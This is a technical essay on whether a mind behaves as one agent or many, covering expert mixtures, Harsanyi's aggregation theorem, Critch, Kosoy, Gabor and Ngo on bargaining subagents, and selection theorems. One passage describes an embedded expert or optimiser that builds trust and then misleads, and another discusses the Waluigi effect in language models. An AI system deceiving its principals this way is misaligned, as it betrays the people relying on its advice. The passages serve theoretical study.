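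The learner needs far less memory if it can go through the tasks several times. For 1,000 tasks and an error rate of 1%, the main factor in the memory requirement, ignoring constants and smaller factors, falls from about 100,000 with one pass to about 316 with four passes and 10 with ten passes. The method shifts weight among several learners towards the more successful ones, much as Hedge does. Chen and colleagues note that a living creature can't repeat its life, but a robot or a self-driving car may routinely return to similar surroundings.

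The critics are right that merging saves nothing for some collections of tasks, at least for a learner that sees each task once. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and the author's claim is about ordinary jobs, which may have much more in common. The disagreement is about how much of a job is structure, which one system can learn once and use everywhere, and how much is arbitrary detail, such as names and preferences, which it has to store item by item. Even if there is a great deal of detail, storing it in separate memories doesn't create separate agents, because one agent can use all of them.

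### Secrets and the cost of integration

One commenter pointed out that copies of the same model may each have information that the others can't see, such as secret documents, private reasoning or the stated wishes of a particular user, and argued that this could bring back the many-agent world that the post dismisses. The bounds for merged experts assume that the merged learner receives every expert's advice in every round, so they don't cover experts that must keep their advice secret.

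Other commenters doubted that skills can be copied as easily as files. If two copies of a system keep learning after they separate, their internal workings may no longer match. A programmer can copy a function from someone else's software in seconds, but fitting it into another program takes work, and the function may contain something harmful. The author conceded little on this point and expected machines to share information far faster and more accurately than people do, eventually by exchanging internal states instead of text.

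A mixture avoids the problem of integration by leaving the experts unchanged and only weighing their advice. The drawbacks are that every expert has to keep running and none learns from the others. The test used for the two clerks was whether evidence that reaches one part can change the judgement of another. The experts fail that test, so they remain separate parts under a common procedure for choosing among them.

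Weighing advice also gives limited protection against an expert with aims of its own. An expert could give excellent advice for 9,999 rounds to gain trust, then mislead the agent in the 10,000th. This does little damage if the agent can lose at most 1 per round, but with a trap the agent could lose everything. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an optimiser inside a larger system has an incentive to appear to share the system's goal, which is a reason to expect such behaviour.

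### Parts that want different things

The deepest objection concerns goals. One commenter described the brain as a large network of subagents with different objectives, and said it would be shocking if they didn't do something like trade. Another thought that parts of a person do trade, although these parts are more abstract than the left and right hemispheres.

The evidence about specialised brain regions in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* doesn't settle this question. Adults with damage to a particular part of the visual cortex can lose the ability to tell faces apart while still recognising objects, and a very rare condition has the opposite effect. This suggests that people have separate machinery for the two tasks, though the machinery is also flexible, since the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading Braille. But the regions that recognise faces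 and objects could still serve the same goal.

All the results about merging experts assume a goal of that kind, because they score every expert with the same loss function. Suppose Ana forecasts the weather well in summer and Ben does so in winter. A separate mixture of the two for each season loses at most two bits compared with using the right forecaster in each season. Now suppose we want to merge their heating preferences in the same way, with one expert that always recommends 18 degrees and another that always recommends 22. The first expert scores better if we measure Ana's discomfort, and the second scores better if we measure Ben's. If we scored the experts by the sum of the two discomforts, as the caretaker does, Hedge would learn to follow a third expert that recommends 20 degrees, but only because we had already decided that Ana and Ben count equally.

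The post suggests that a unified intelligence would have no use for currency, because currency exists only while people can't verify and compare each other's utility functions. Reading each other's minds would save Ana and Ben from lying and guessing, but they could still disagree. Ana may know exactly how much Ben wants the house at 22 degrees and still want it at 18. They would have to settle that by bargaining or by some other rule, and no bound on merging experts provides such a rule.

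## When do separate sub-agents act as one?

Ana and Ben still need a rule for trading one person's comfort against the other's. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under some natural conditions, all such rules have the same form. Suppose each member of a group satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the group's own preferences satisfy them too, and everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that if every member finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group. This last requirement is the Pareto condition. The group must then maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with no negative weights:

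$$U=w_1u_1+w_2u_2+\dots+w_nu_n$$

The proof starts from the Pareto condition, which makes the group indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. Under the axioms, the group's utility for an even mixture of two lotteries is also halfway between its utilities for each. Together, these two facts make the dependence linear, which gives the weighted sum.

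In the house with the heater, Ana's discomfort is the squared distance from 18 degrees, and Ben's is the squared distance from 22. If Ana's discomfort has weight $w$ and Ben's has weight $1-w$, the best temperature is $18w+22(1-w)$. Equal weights give the caretaker's 20 degrees, and a weight of three quarters for Ana gives 19. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Even "equal weights" is meaningless without a common unit for the two people's discomfort, because doubling Ana's numbers and halving her weight leaves the best temperature unchanged.

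A group that meets these conditions acts as one agent, however many members it has. Agreement about probabilities is the condition most likely to fail.

### When beliefs differ as well

Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and Ben thinks it is 0.1. Their household might try to combine their beliefs into one probability and their tastes into one utility function. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, proved that such attempts generally conflict with the Pareto condition unless one member dictates.

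Bets that affect only one person show why. In one, Ana gains 1 unit of comfort if it rains and loses 4 if it doesn't. She expects to gain half a unit, so if the household gives her any weight, it should accept, which requires a probability of rain above 0.8. Varying the stakes shows that the household's probability must be exactly 0.9, the same as Ana's. But by the same argument, bets that affect only Ben require it to be 0.1, the same as his. The household can therefore have a single probability only if it ignores one of them.

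### Influence follows prediction

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) drops the requirement of a single probability. He considers two players who know each other's beliefs and goals and build a machine to act for them. They want its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one player without being worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs. The machine can choose a whole policy at random at the start, so the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities is convex. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities.

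Critch worked out what this implies for each later decision. After a history $h$, the machine should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1P_1(h)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid h,a]+w_2P_2(h)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid h,a]$$

Here $P_1(h)$ is the probability that player 1 gave to the machine's observations, given the machine's actions, and $\mathbb{E}_1$ is the expectation under player 1's beliefs. Each player's weight is therefore multiplied by how well that player predicted what the machine has seen. If the players have the same beliefs, the two factors are equal and the weights reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

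Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and the heater observes the weather before it sets the temperature. After rain, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, so they become 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben.

| Weather | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Temperature | Ana's discomfort | Ben's discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18.4 | 0.16 | 12.96 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.9 | 21.6 | 12.96 | 0.16 |

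Ana is fairly sure of rain, so she expects a discomfort of 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 12.96, or 1.44. Ben expects the same because he is fairly sure of dry weather. Both prefer this to a constant 20 degrees, which gives each of them a discomfort of 4. In effect, they have bet on the weather, and whoever is right gets the more comfortable temperature.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole one is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 27. A robot with fixed weights always splits the cake in half if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives it all to one person whatever the colour. At the borderline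 weights, the robot could use the colour to break ties, but Critch found that one person would still expect no more than 20.

The shift in influence can become extreme over many days. If Ana and Ben make the same forecasts every day, the ratio of their weights is $9^d$, where $d$ is the number of wet days minus the number of dry ones. With three more wet days than dry, Ana has 729 times Ben's weight and the house is at about 18 degrees. Both accepted this in advance because each expected to win. The loser will want to withdraw, as with David and John's contract over pizza, so something has to hold them to the policy.

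Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two players exactly when it is optimal for a single agent who believes that a hidden coin toss decided, before the start, both how the world works and what matters. If the coin landed one way, Ana is right about the weather and only her comfort counts, and otherwise the same is true of Ben. The household therefore has one prior and one utility function, but the value of a warm house depends on the coin, and rain is evidence that Ana's comfort is what counts.

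Critch acknowledges that treating a moral question as a hidden fact looks like a confusion, but adds that many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world. If a person approximates a Pareto-optimal mixture of several outlooks, shifting towards one of them might feel like discovering the answer.

His theorem doesn't choose the starting weights, and serving Alice alone counts as Pareto-optimal. Players may also lie about their beliefs or goals to gain influence. The theorem also assumes that the players have nothing left to learn from each other. If Ben knows that Ana has seen a satellite picture, he should change his forecast rather than bet against hers. Sub-agents with a shared store of evidence would have fewer lasting disagreements to bet on, so they might behave almost as if they had Harsanyi's fixed weights.

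### Copies that reason alike

Critch's players agree on a policy and build a machine that keeps to it, but the parts of a mind may have nobody to enforce an agreement. Superrationality is cooperation between reasoners who know they reason alike, and Kosoy's work on it suggests how several agents in one mind could behave as a single agent without enforcement.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* begins with two copies of one learner that repeatedly play a symmetric game. The copies either use no randomness or use the same random numbers, so they always make the same move. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, even a simple learner therefore finds out that cooperating pays 3 coins and defecting pays 1.

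Copies can also have different roles. Suppose one wakes up as Ana and the other as Ben, and each observes which role it has. They still share a single policy that specifies what to do in each role. Each copy can treat the situation as a Newcomb problem in which a predictor plays the other role by working out what the agent would do there. Kosoy expresses this as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis and calls it the clone law.

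Murphy, the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case, must predict the agent's behaviour in every role before chance assigns one. Otherwise Murphy could cheat by correctly predicting the agent's behaviour only in the role it gets.

The best policy under the clone law maximises the sum of the roles' utilities, each weighted by the prior probability of having that role. This is Harsanyi's formula, reached without bargaining. If the roles are equally likely, both copies keep the house at 20 degrees. If Ana's role has a probability of three quarters, they keep it at 19, and the copy in Ben's role accepts this because the policy was best before it knew its role. Kosoy notes that the prior therefore defines a notion of fairness. The copies can't correct the prior by observation, because they can't infer from what they see how likely each role was.

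No efficient learner for the clone law is known yet. Murphy has to remember the relevant part of an entire policy, so no finite-state environment can represent the law. Exact copies are also a poor model of sub-agents that specialise, because those sub-agents don't run the same code. For inexact copies, Kosoy suggests giving each agent a description of its utility function when it wakes up, so that one policy covers all the possible goals. She hopes to prove that agents with similar priors have similar policies and therefore play nearly Pareto-optimally. So far she has an argument for games that have a single Pareto-optimal outcome and whose possible payoff tables all rank the outcomes in the same order.

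Kosoy also thinks imperfect optimisation could lead to cooperation, even between agents that aren't copies. Suppose players choose better strategies more often, but not always. Over 100 rounds against an opponent that always defects, Tit-for-Tat earns 99 coins and constant defection earns 100. Against Tit-for-Tat, the same strategies earn 300 and 104. Tit-for-Tat therefore earns more on average if the opponent has more than about a 0.5% chance of playing it, and players who sometimes choose the second-best strategy will easily exceed that chance. Kosoy conjectures that imperfect optimisation leads to Pareto-optimal play in repeated games generally, if the strategies have finite but sufficient memory.

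### Haggling

Hanna Gabor developed another of Kosoy's ideas in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), which drops the assumption that the agents are copies. They play the same game over and over. Each knows its own rewards but not necessarily the others', and has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others behave. The lists and priors can differ from one agent to the next. Each agent follows the same protocol:

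1. Find the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far.
2. Keep only those that promise the highest utility.
3. Choose one of these at random, using the prior weights.
4. Work out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. Follow this policy until an observation contradicts the hypothesis, then return to step 1.

A hypothesis here is a machine with finitely many states. For each state and each action by the agent, it lists the replies that the other agents might make. For example, the hypothesis "my opponent plays Tit-for-Tat" allows exactly one reply each time. Every agent also has the hypothesis "anything can happen", which no observation can contradict, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

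Every hypothesis must also give the agent a way back to its starting state, which excludes traps.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves a guarantee for one agent that follows the protocol. If a hypothesis on the agent's list is true, then as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the agent earns at least that hypothesis's value, which is the most it could guarantee itself if it knew the hypothesis was true. The agent tries the hypotheses with the highest values first, so any false hypothesis it follows has at least as high a value as the true one. Until an observation contradicts the false hypothesis, the agent earns roughly that hypothesis's value, apart from some short stretches. The list is finite and the agent never returns to a refuted hypothesis, so these stretches have little effect on what it earns over a long enough time.

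This doesn't establish what happens when all the agents follow the protocol. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gabor expects both to start by defecting, because each has a simple hypothesis that the other will let itself be exploited. When both hypotheses fail, the players try less ambitious ones and lower their demands, like a buyer and a seller who started far apart.

To settle on cooperation, the players need what Gabor calls password hypotheses. Such a hypothesis might predict that once the agent has made a particular sequence of moves, the password, the opponent will cooperate for as long as the agent does. If both players finish their passwords in the same round, they start cooperating and neither sees a reason to stop. Gabor argues that this is likely to happen before they run out of passwords if password hypotheses have a large enough share of the prior and the passwords vary enough in length.

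The result depends on how ambitious each player's hypotheses are. If the players are similar, they probably cooperate most of the time. If one has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, it probably ends up cooperating while the other sometimes defects. If one has far fewer, it soon settles for the one coin per round that it can guarantee itself, and the other player most likely ends up with one coin too.

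Gabor conjectures that two players always end up either close to a Pareto-optimal result or with one of them earning only what it can guarantee itself. Kosoy, who guided the work, wrote in a review that the argument is informal and doesn't yet amount to a rigorous conjecture. The protocol also excludes probabilistic hypotheses, so the only hypothesis that fits an opponent who defects at random on 10% of moves is that anything can happen.

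With more than two players, even the informal argument for Pareto-optimal results fails. Gabor describes a game in which each of three players names a partner, and two who name each other share a cake. Eventually two players match and have no reason to change, which leaves the third with nothing. In another of her games, two players lower their demands until they can guarantee themselves a payoff, and stop there even though all three could have done better. Bargaining among the many parts of a mind might therefore produce factions instead of a single agent.

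A single agent's utility function can only partly explain some good compromises between sub-agents. In Gabor's example, two friends prefer different pubs but would rather be together at either one than alone at their favourite. She expects haggling to lead them to split their time between the pubs. If their preferences are symmetric, an agent that maximised the equally weighted sum of their utilities would be indifferent between the pubs. Alternating would be optimal for it, but so would always going to the first, so its utility function doesn't explain why the friends alternate.

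### Agents made of agents

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sees cases like this as a reason not to treat the weighted sum as the ideal for a group. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities are proportional to how much cake they get. Maximising a weighted sum then gives all the cake to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same total, so even the smallest incentive could send the whole cake to one person. Tossing a coin would be fair, but an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results.

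Ngo also objects that the weighted sum depends on knowing what the members want, which they can lie about. He would have sub-agents bargain over procedures that reward honesty. In a familiar example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. In his sketch of a mind, sub-agents trade in a prediction market, bid for control of actions, and vote on values. The market's prices are the mind's beliefs and the results of the votes are its goals, so both emerge from cooperation between its parts. He wants this theory to be scale-free, applying equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries.

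Jan Kulveit has a similar aim, which he calls hierarchical agency. In the comments on his post, he pointed out that the larger agent need not be more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has only a little agency of its own. In his dialogue *Hierarchical Agency*, the other speaker reviews existing theories that might describe such a hierarchy. Category theory lets objects combine into larger objects of the same type, but may leave out beliefs and goals. Models of many agents usually put them all on one level. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants, handles several levels but treats the agents and the rules as different kinds of object.

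### When every member gains

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model an agent at every level as a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes. The distribution represents both what the agent expects and what it wants. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They chose the logarithm because training a neural network usually means raising the log-probability it gives to the training data.

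Sub-agents combine by logarithmic pooling. If agent $i$ has distribution $P_i$ and weight $\beta_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, the group's distribution is

$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of the product is the weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. However, the group gives each outcome a probability instead of always choosing the best.

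A member gains if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. The gain is

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i]-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]=H(P_i)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. KL is never negative, so a member can gain only if the group's distribution is more concentrated than its own.

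Suppose Ana and Ben are planning an evening together. Both like dinner best, but they disagree about the alternatives.

| Distribution | Dinner | Film | Concert | Each person's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | – |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | – |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.902 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary average | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.265 |

The logarithmic pool makes dinner more likely because each member nearly rules out the other's second choice. This is an example of Lee and colleagues' theorem that every member can gain when there are at least three outcomes.

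They also prove that the members can't all gain under an ordinary average. The entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average entropy of its members, and the KL terms in the formula for the gain can only lower the gains further. The weighted average of the members' gains therefore can't be positive.

With only two outcomes, even logarithmic pooling leaves at least one member worse off whenever the members disagree. If one agent gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the pooled probability lies between the two. The first agent would gain only if the pooled probability were above 0.9, so it loses. If the two agents' probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half, both agents lose.

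Three outcomes don't guarantee success either. Suppose one agent assigns the outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first agent gains only if the first outcome becomes more than 80% likely, and the second gains only if the second outcome does, so no choice of weights can satisfy both agents.

The gains are less impressive than they look, because the theory compares the group with members who act at random. On her own, Ana would go to a concert on 1% of evenings, although it is her least favourite option. If she always chose dinner, she would gain about 0.317, roughly ten times what she gains from the pool. Joining Ben helps her only because it makes her choose dinner more often. An agent that always took its favourite option couldn't gain from any pool.

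Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different agents, from two upwards. A fair coin could be the pool of agents that give heads 0.9 and 0.1, or of agents that give it 0.6 and 0.4. Being able to write a system as a pool is therefore no evidence that it has parts. Requiring that every member gains is much stricter, but an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own sub-agents loses. This is awkward for a theory meant to work at every scale.

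Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile persona. They prove that if a benevolent component gains enough weight while the pool hardly changes, and no component aligned with it loses weight, then an opposed component must gain weight. Most of this follows from the assumption that the pool hardly changes, since something must then offset the benevolent component's added weight. They also caution that the components needn't correspond to any identifiable persona or circuit in a real model.

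### How large must a part be?

A critic of Ngo's view accepted that an agent can contain useful sub-agents but objected to defining agency in terms of them. If every agent consists of cooperating agents, the division never ends, and it is unclear why molecules made of atoms wouldn't count as agents. A simple chess program has a goal and a search method but no sub-agents. Describing an agent as a group of sub-agents is useful only if the parts are large enough, relative to the whole, to count as negotiators with their own objectives whose compromise determines what the whole does.

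The critic's example is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that specialise in floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing. None of them can survive alone, and the colony behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. The critic expects that strong selection for performance will generally turn sub-agents into components that serve a single purpose.

Ngo replied that the division into sub-agents does end. The smallest agents have tasks so small that planning and habit are hard to tell apart, such as picking up a cup within the next second. He agreed that parts stop mattering for an agent that can plan for everything, as the best chess programs nearly can. An agent that can't do this needs parts that think in different terms. One part might propose a clever plan, and another might be unable to find the flaw but know from experience that such plans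 fail. If both parts had to use the same concepts, the agent could lose that warning.

This is a good reason to keep different kinds of knowledge, but a weaker reason to think the parts have different goals. Both parts in Ngo's example want the plan to succeed. The experts in the previous section also shared a goal but disagreed, and a common procedure could weigh their advice without any negotiation.

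The critic also doubted that a coalition would last, because its members could choose a leader at random and then behave as a single expected-utility maximiser. Ngo answered that this would be far from Pareto-optimal. That depends on how much the members gain from compromise. If Ana and Ben toss a coin for permanent control of the heater, each expects a discomfort of 8, compared with 4 at a constant 20 degrees, so they should compromise. But if their utilities were proportional to their shares of a cake, tossing a coin for the whole cake would give each the same expected utility as splitting it equally, so they would lose nothing by choosing a leader.

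## What must a competent agent contain?

The example of the household with the heater named its members, but an observer of an unfamiliar agent may know only how well it performs. Very different mechanisms can perform equally well, as the table and the two clerks did on the slot machines. Even so, some theorems show what information an agent must hold, given how well it performs. Wentworth calls results of this type selection theorems, because they describe what training or evolution must produce if it selects for a certain kind of performance.

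### Two older results

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator observes the state of a system and picks a response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the outcome's entropy.

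Conant and Ashby prove much less than they claim in their title. Their theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, as Richens and Everitt point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Conant and Ashby call this function a model because it assigns a response to every state, but it could assign the same response to all of them. For example, if a guard controls a gate and the outcome is who gets in, he can make the outcome perfectly predictable by always keeping the gate locked. He is then a perfect regulator, even if he never looks at the visitors and knows nothing about them.

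The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in 1976, fits its name better. If a tank leaks 2 litres a minute and a controller adds half of the shortfall every minute, the level settles 4 litres below the target, because the controller adds 2 litres only when 4 are missing. If the controller also keeps a running total of past shortfalls and adds a tenth of that total every minute, the level returns to the target. The total settles at 20, so the controller keeps adding 2 litres a minute with no shortfall.

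When there is nothing to correct, the running total stays constant. A steady leak is also constant, so the running total is a very simple model of it. To cancel a leak that rose and fell in a regular cycle, the controller would need a component that cycles at the same rate. Francis and Wonham proved that a controller must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance if it is to remove the error completely and keep doing so after small changes to the system. Their proof covers only linear systems and perfect control. The four newer theorems below allow for agents that sometimes fail, with failure measured by regret.

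### Coping with a changed environment

A farmer who uses a barometer to decide whether to bring in the hay needs to know only that low readings go with rain. If a child glues the needle in place, the farmer should ignore the barometer. To work this out, the farmer must know that air pressure moves the needle and that the needle doesn't bring the rain. A record of past readings and weather doesn't contain this information, because it would look the same if the needle did bring the rain.

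Richens and Everitt generalise the example. They describe the environment with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from every cause to each of its direct effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing the needle at "low" or adding ten to every reading. The agent is told which intervention has happened and has to choose well without any practice in the changed environment.

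The theorem applies to any agent whose regret is at most $\delta$ after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. Such an agent's policy determines an approximate causal network of everything that affects its utility. The errors in the network's probabilities are zero when $\delta$ is zero and grow in proportion to $\delta$ while it is small. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct network can work out a low-regret policy for all of these interventions and mixtures.

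The proof recovers the network from the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a street trader takes either umbrellas or ice cream to market. Umbrellas earn 10 coins in rain and nothing in dry weather, and ice cream does the reverse, so the trader should take umbrellas when the chance of rain is above one half. We want to find the chance of rain in a west wind using only the trader's choices.

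Suppose we tell the trader that we will make the wind blow from the west with probability $q$ and otherwise make the day dry. At $q=0$ the trader takes ice cream. If the trader switches to umbrellas at $q=0.625$, then 0.625 times the chance of rain in a west wind must equal 0.5, so that chance is 0.8. Next, we make the wind blow from the east with probability $q$ and otherwise make it rain. If the trader switches from umbrellas to ice cream at about $q=0.714$, the chance of rain in an east wind is 0.3. The two chances differ, so the wind affects the rain. If the wind also affected the takings directly, we could check in the same way whether forcing it to rain would change the wind. The general proof repeats such comparisons to recover every arrow and every probability.

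Nobody can control the wind, but the proof needs only the trader's answers. We can learn a surprising amount from these answers, given that the trader makes a single choice and may never observe the variables whose relations we recover. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and recovered networks from agents with various regret bounds.

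The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning the exceptions have probability zero if the environment's parameters are drawn at random from any smooth distribution. In one type of exception, a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. If the wind affected the trader's takings only in this way, the choices of a trader maximising expected takings would not reveal the effect. Weak causal links can also disappear from the recovered network once the agent has some regret.

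The assumptions are a more serious limitation. The agent's decision must not influence any environmental variable that affects its utility, which rules out most control problems, including Markov decision processes. Richens and Everitt expected that this condition could be dropped from the proof, and Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025. The agent must also cope with every local intervention on every variable. The 2024 paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a new treatment. A good doctor can manage many such changes, but surely not every conceivable one. An agent that copes with fewer changes presumably has some causal knowledge, but the theorem doesn't establish how much.

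### Pursuing many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent that pursues a wide enough range of goals must have an internal representation of the world. In their setting, the environment stays the same and only the goals vary. For such agents, they reject the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from interacting with it without any internal representation.

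The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no fixed reward. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from every state to every other, so there are no traps. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and a history and returns an action, and it doesn't have to satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

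Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every such probability, with

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n+1/n$.

### Reading a probability from a robot's choices

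Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens on 30% of pushes. We want to learn this number from the robot without touching the door. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can ring a bell and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or sound a horn and then have the door open more than $k$ times in ten pushes. The robot can take as long as it likes between pushes to close the door and come back, so only chance determines how many of the ten pushes open it.

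| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Horn |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Horn |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Horn |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Bell |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Bell |

An optimal robot switches from the horn to the bell at $k=3$, and dividing 3 by the number of pushes gives 0.3. In general, the switch happens at the median number of openings, which is never more than one away from the average. We only need to see the robot's first action for each value of $k$, so the robot never has to push the door.

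A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much. Suppose the robot is only guaranteed to achieve at least half of the best possible chance of success. At $k=2$ it could choose the bell, because the bell's 0.38 chance is more than half of the horn's 0.62. At $k=1$ it has to choose the horn, because the bell's chance is only 0.15, less than half of the horn's 0.85. The next table shows how far the switch can move. Each push requires two sub-goals (pushing the closed door and getting the result) and the bell or horn adds one, so the depth of the goal is one more than twice the number of pushes.

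| Pushes | Goal depth | First $k$ at which the robot rings the bell | Estimate | Error allowed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 2 to 4 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 201 | 28 to 32 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 294 to 306 | 0.294 to 0.306 | 0.02 |

With deep enough goals, we can recover $P$ as accurately as we like for any failure rate below 1. This holds even for an agent that might nearly always fail, because even a lenient limit on failure tightly constrains the agent's choices when goals are long. For example, a robot that bet the door would open more than 3,500 times in 10,000 pushes would have almost no chance of success, so a robot guaranteed to achieve at least a tenth of the best possible chance can't make that bet.

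The robot also has to choose between the bell and the horn before it pushes the door. In the learning problems of earlier sections, an agent could start out ignorant and make up for it later. Here a wrong first action works like a trap, built into the goal rather than the environment, because no amount of experience with the door can undo it. The theorem therefore describes an agent that has already learned its environment. A robot of the type Brooks had in mind, which learns about each door by pushing it, would fail many of these goals but could still be useful.

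Rare events don't affect the robot's choices unless the goals are very long. If the door opened once in 2,000 pushes, it would stay shut throughout 1,000 pushes about 61% of the time, so the best robot would ring the bell at $k=0$. It would make the same choices if the door never opened.

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use the procedure to extract a model of a domain they don't understand from an agent that is competent in it. But they would first need to know that the agent is competent. They could test how often the robot achieves its goals, but the same trials would show directly how often the door opens. The procedure is most useful when there is another reason to trust the agent, such as a good record on similar tasks. It can also recover the agent's beliefs instead of facts. If the robot chooses well according to its own model, in which the door opens on 60% of pushes,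 the procedure returns 0.6 even if the true rate is different.

### Agents with one-step goals

The formula above gives no useful bound for goals of depth one, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one. An agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action" needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve each goal. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were. The agent's choices are therefore consistent with any value of any transition probability.

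This proof relies on ties between actions. If we ruled out ties, the agent's choices would show which of two actions was more likely to reach a given set of states, but the probabilities themselves could still be almost anything. The either-or goal with ten pushes reveals more because it makes the agent compare one action's effects with a number.

### What the experiment shows

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The table gives the average error.

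| Steps of training | Error at maximum goal depth 10 | At depth 50 | At depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any failure rate below 1. The procedure still worked well as long as the agents did well on average. Asking about longer goals helped up to a depth of about 50. Beyond that, most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' mistakes about their environment, since 500 steps across 100 state-action pairs provide only about five observations of each pair.

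However, each of these agents was built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there from the agent's choices alone. It doesn't test the more controversial claim that an agent designed without a model must have acquired one anyway. That claim rests on the proof, and Richens and colleagues point out that even the proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

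### Bets and average regret

Those two theorems require good performance in every case, and most of their proofs assume that the agent can see everything relevant or is told what has changed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens several of these conditions. The agent may randomize its actions and see only part of the state, and its regret has to be low only on average over some collection of tasks.

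All the tasks are bets. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8 and the agent has to bet for or against it. The best policy wins with probability 0.8. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability $w$ wins with probability $0.8-0.6w$, so it loses a fraction $0.75w$ of what it could have had. In general, if the event's probability differs from one half by $m$, the fraction lost is

$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

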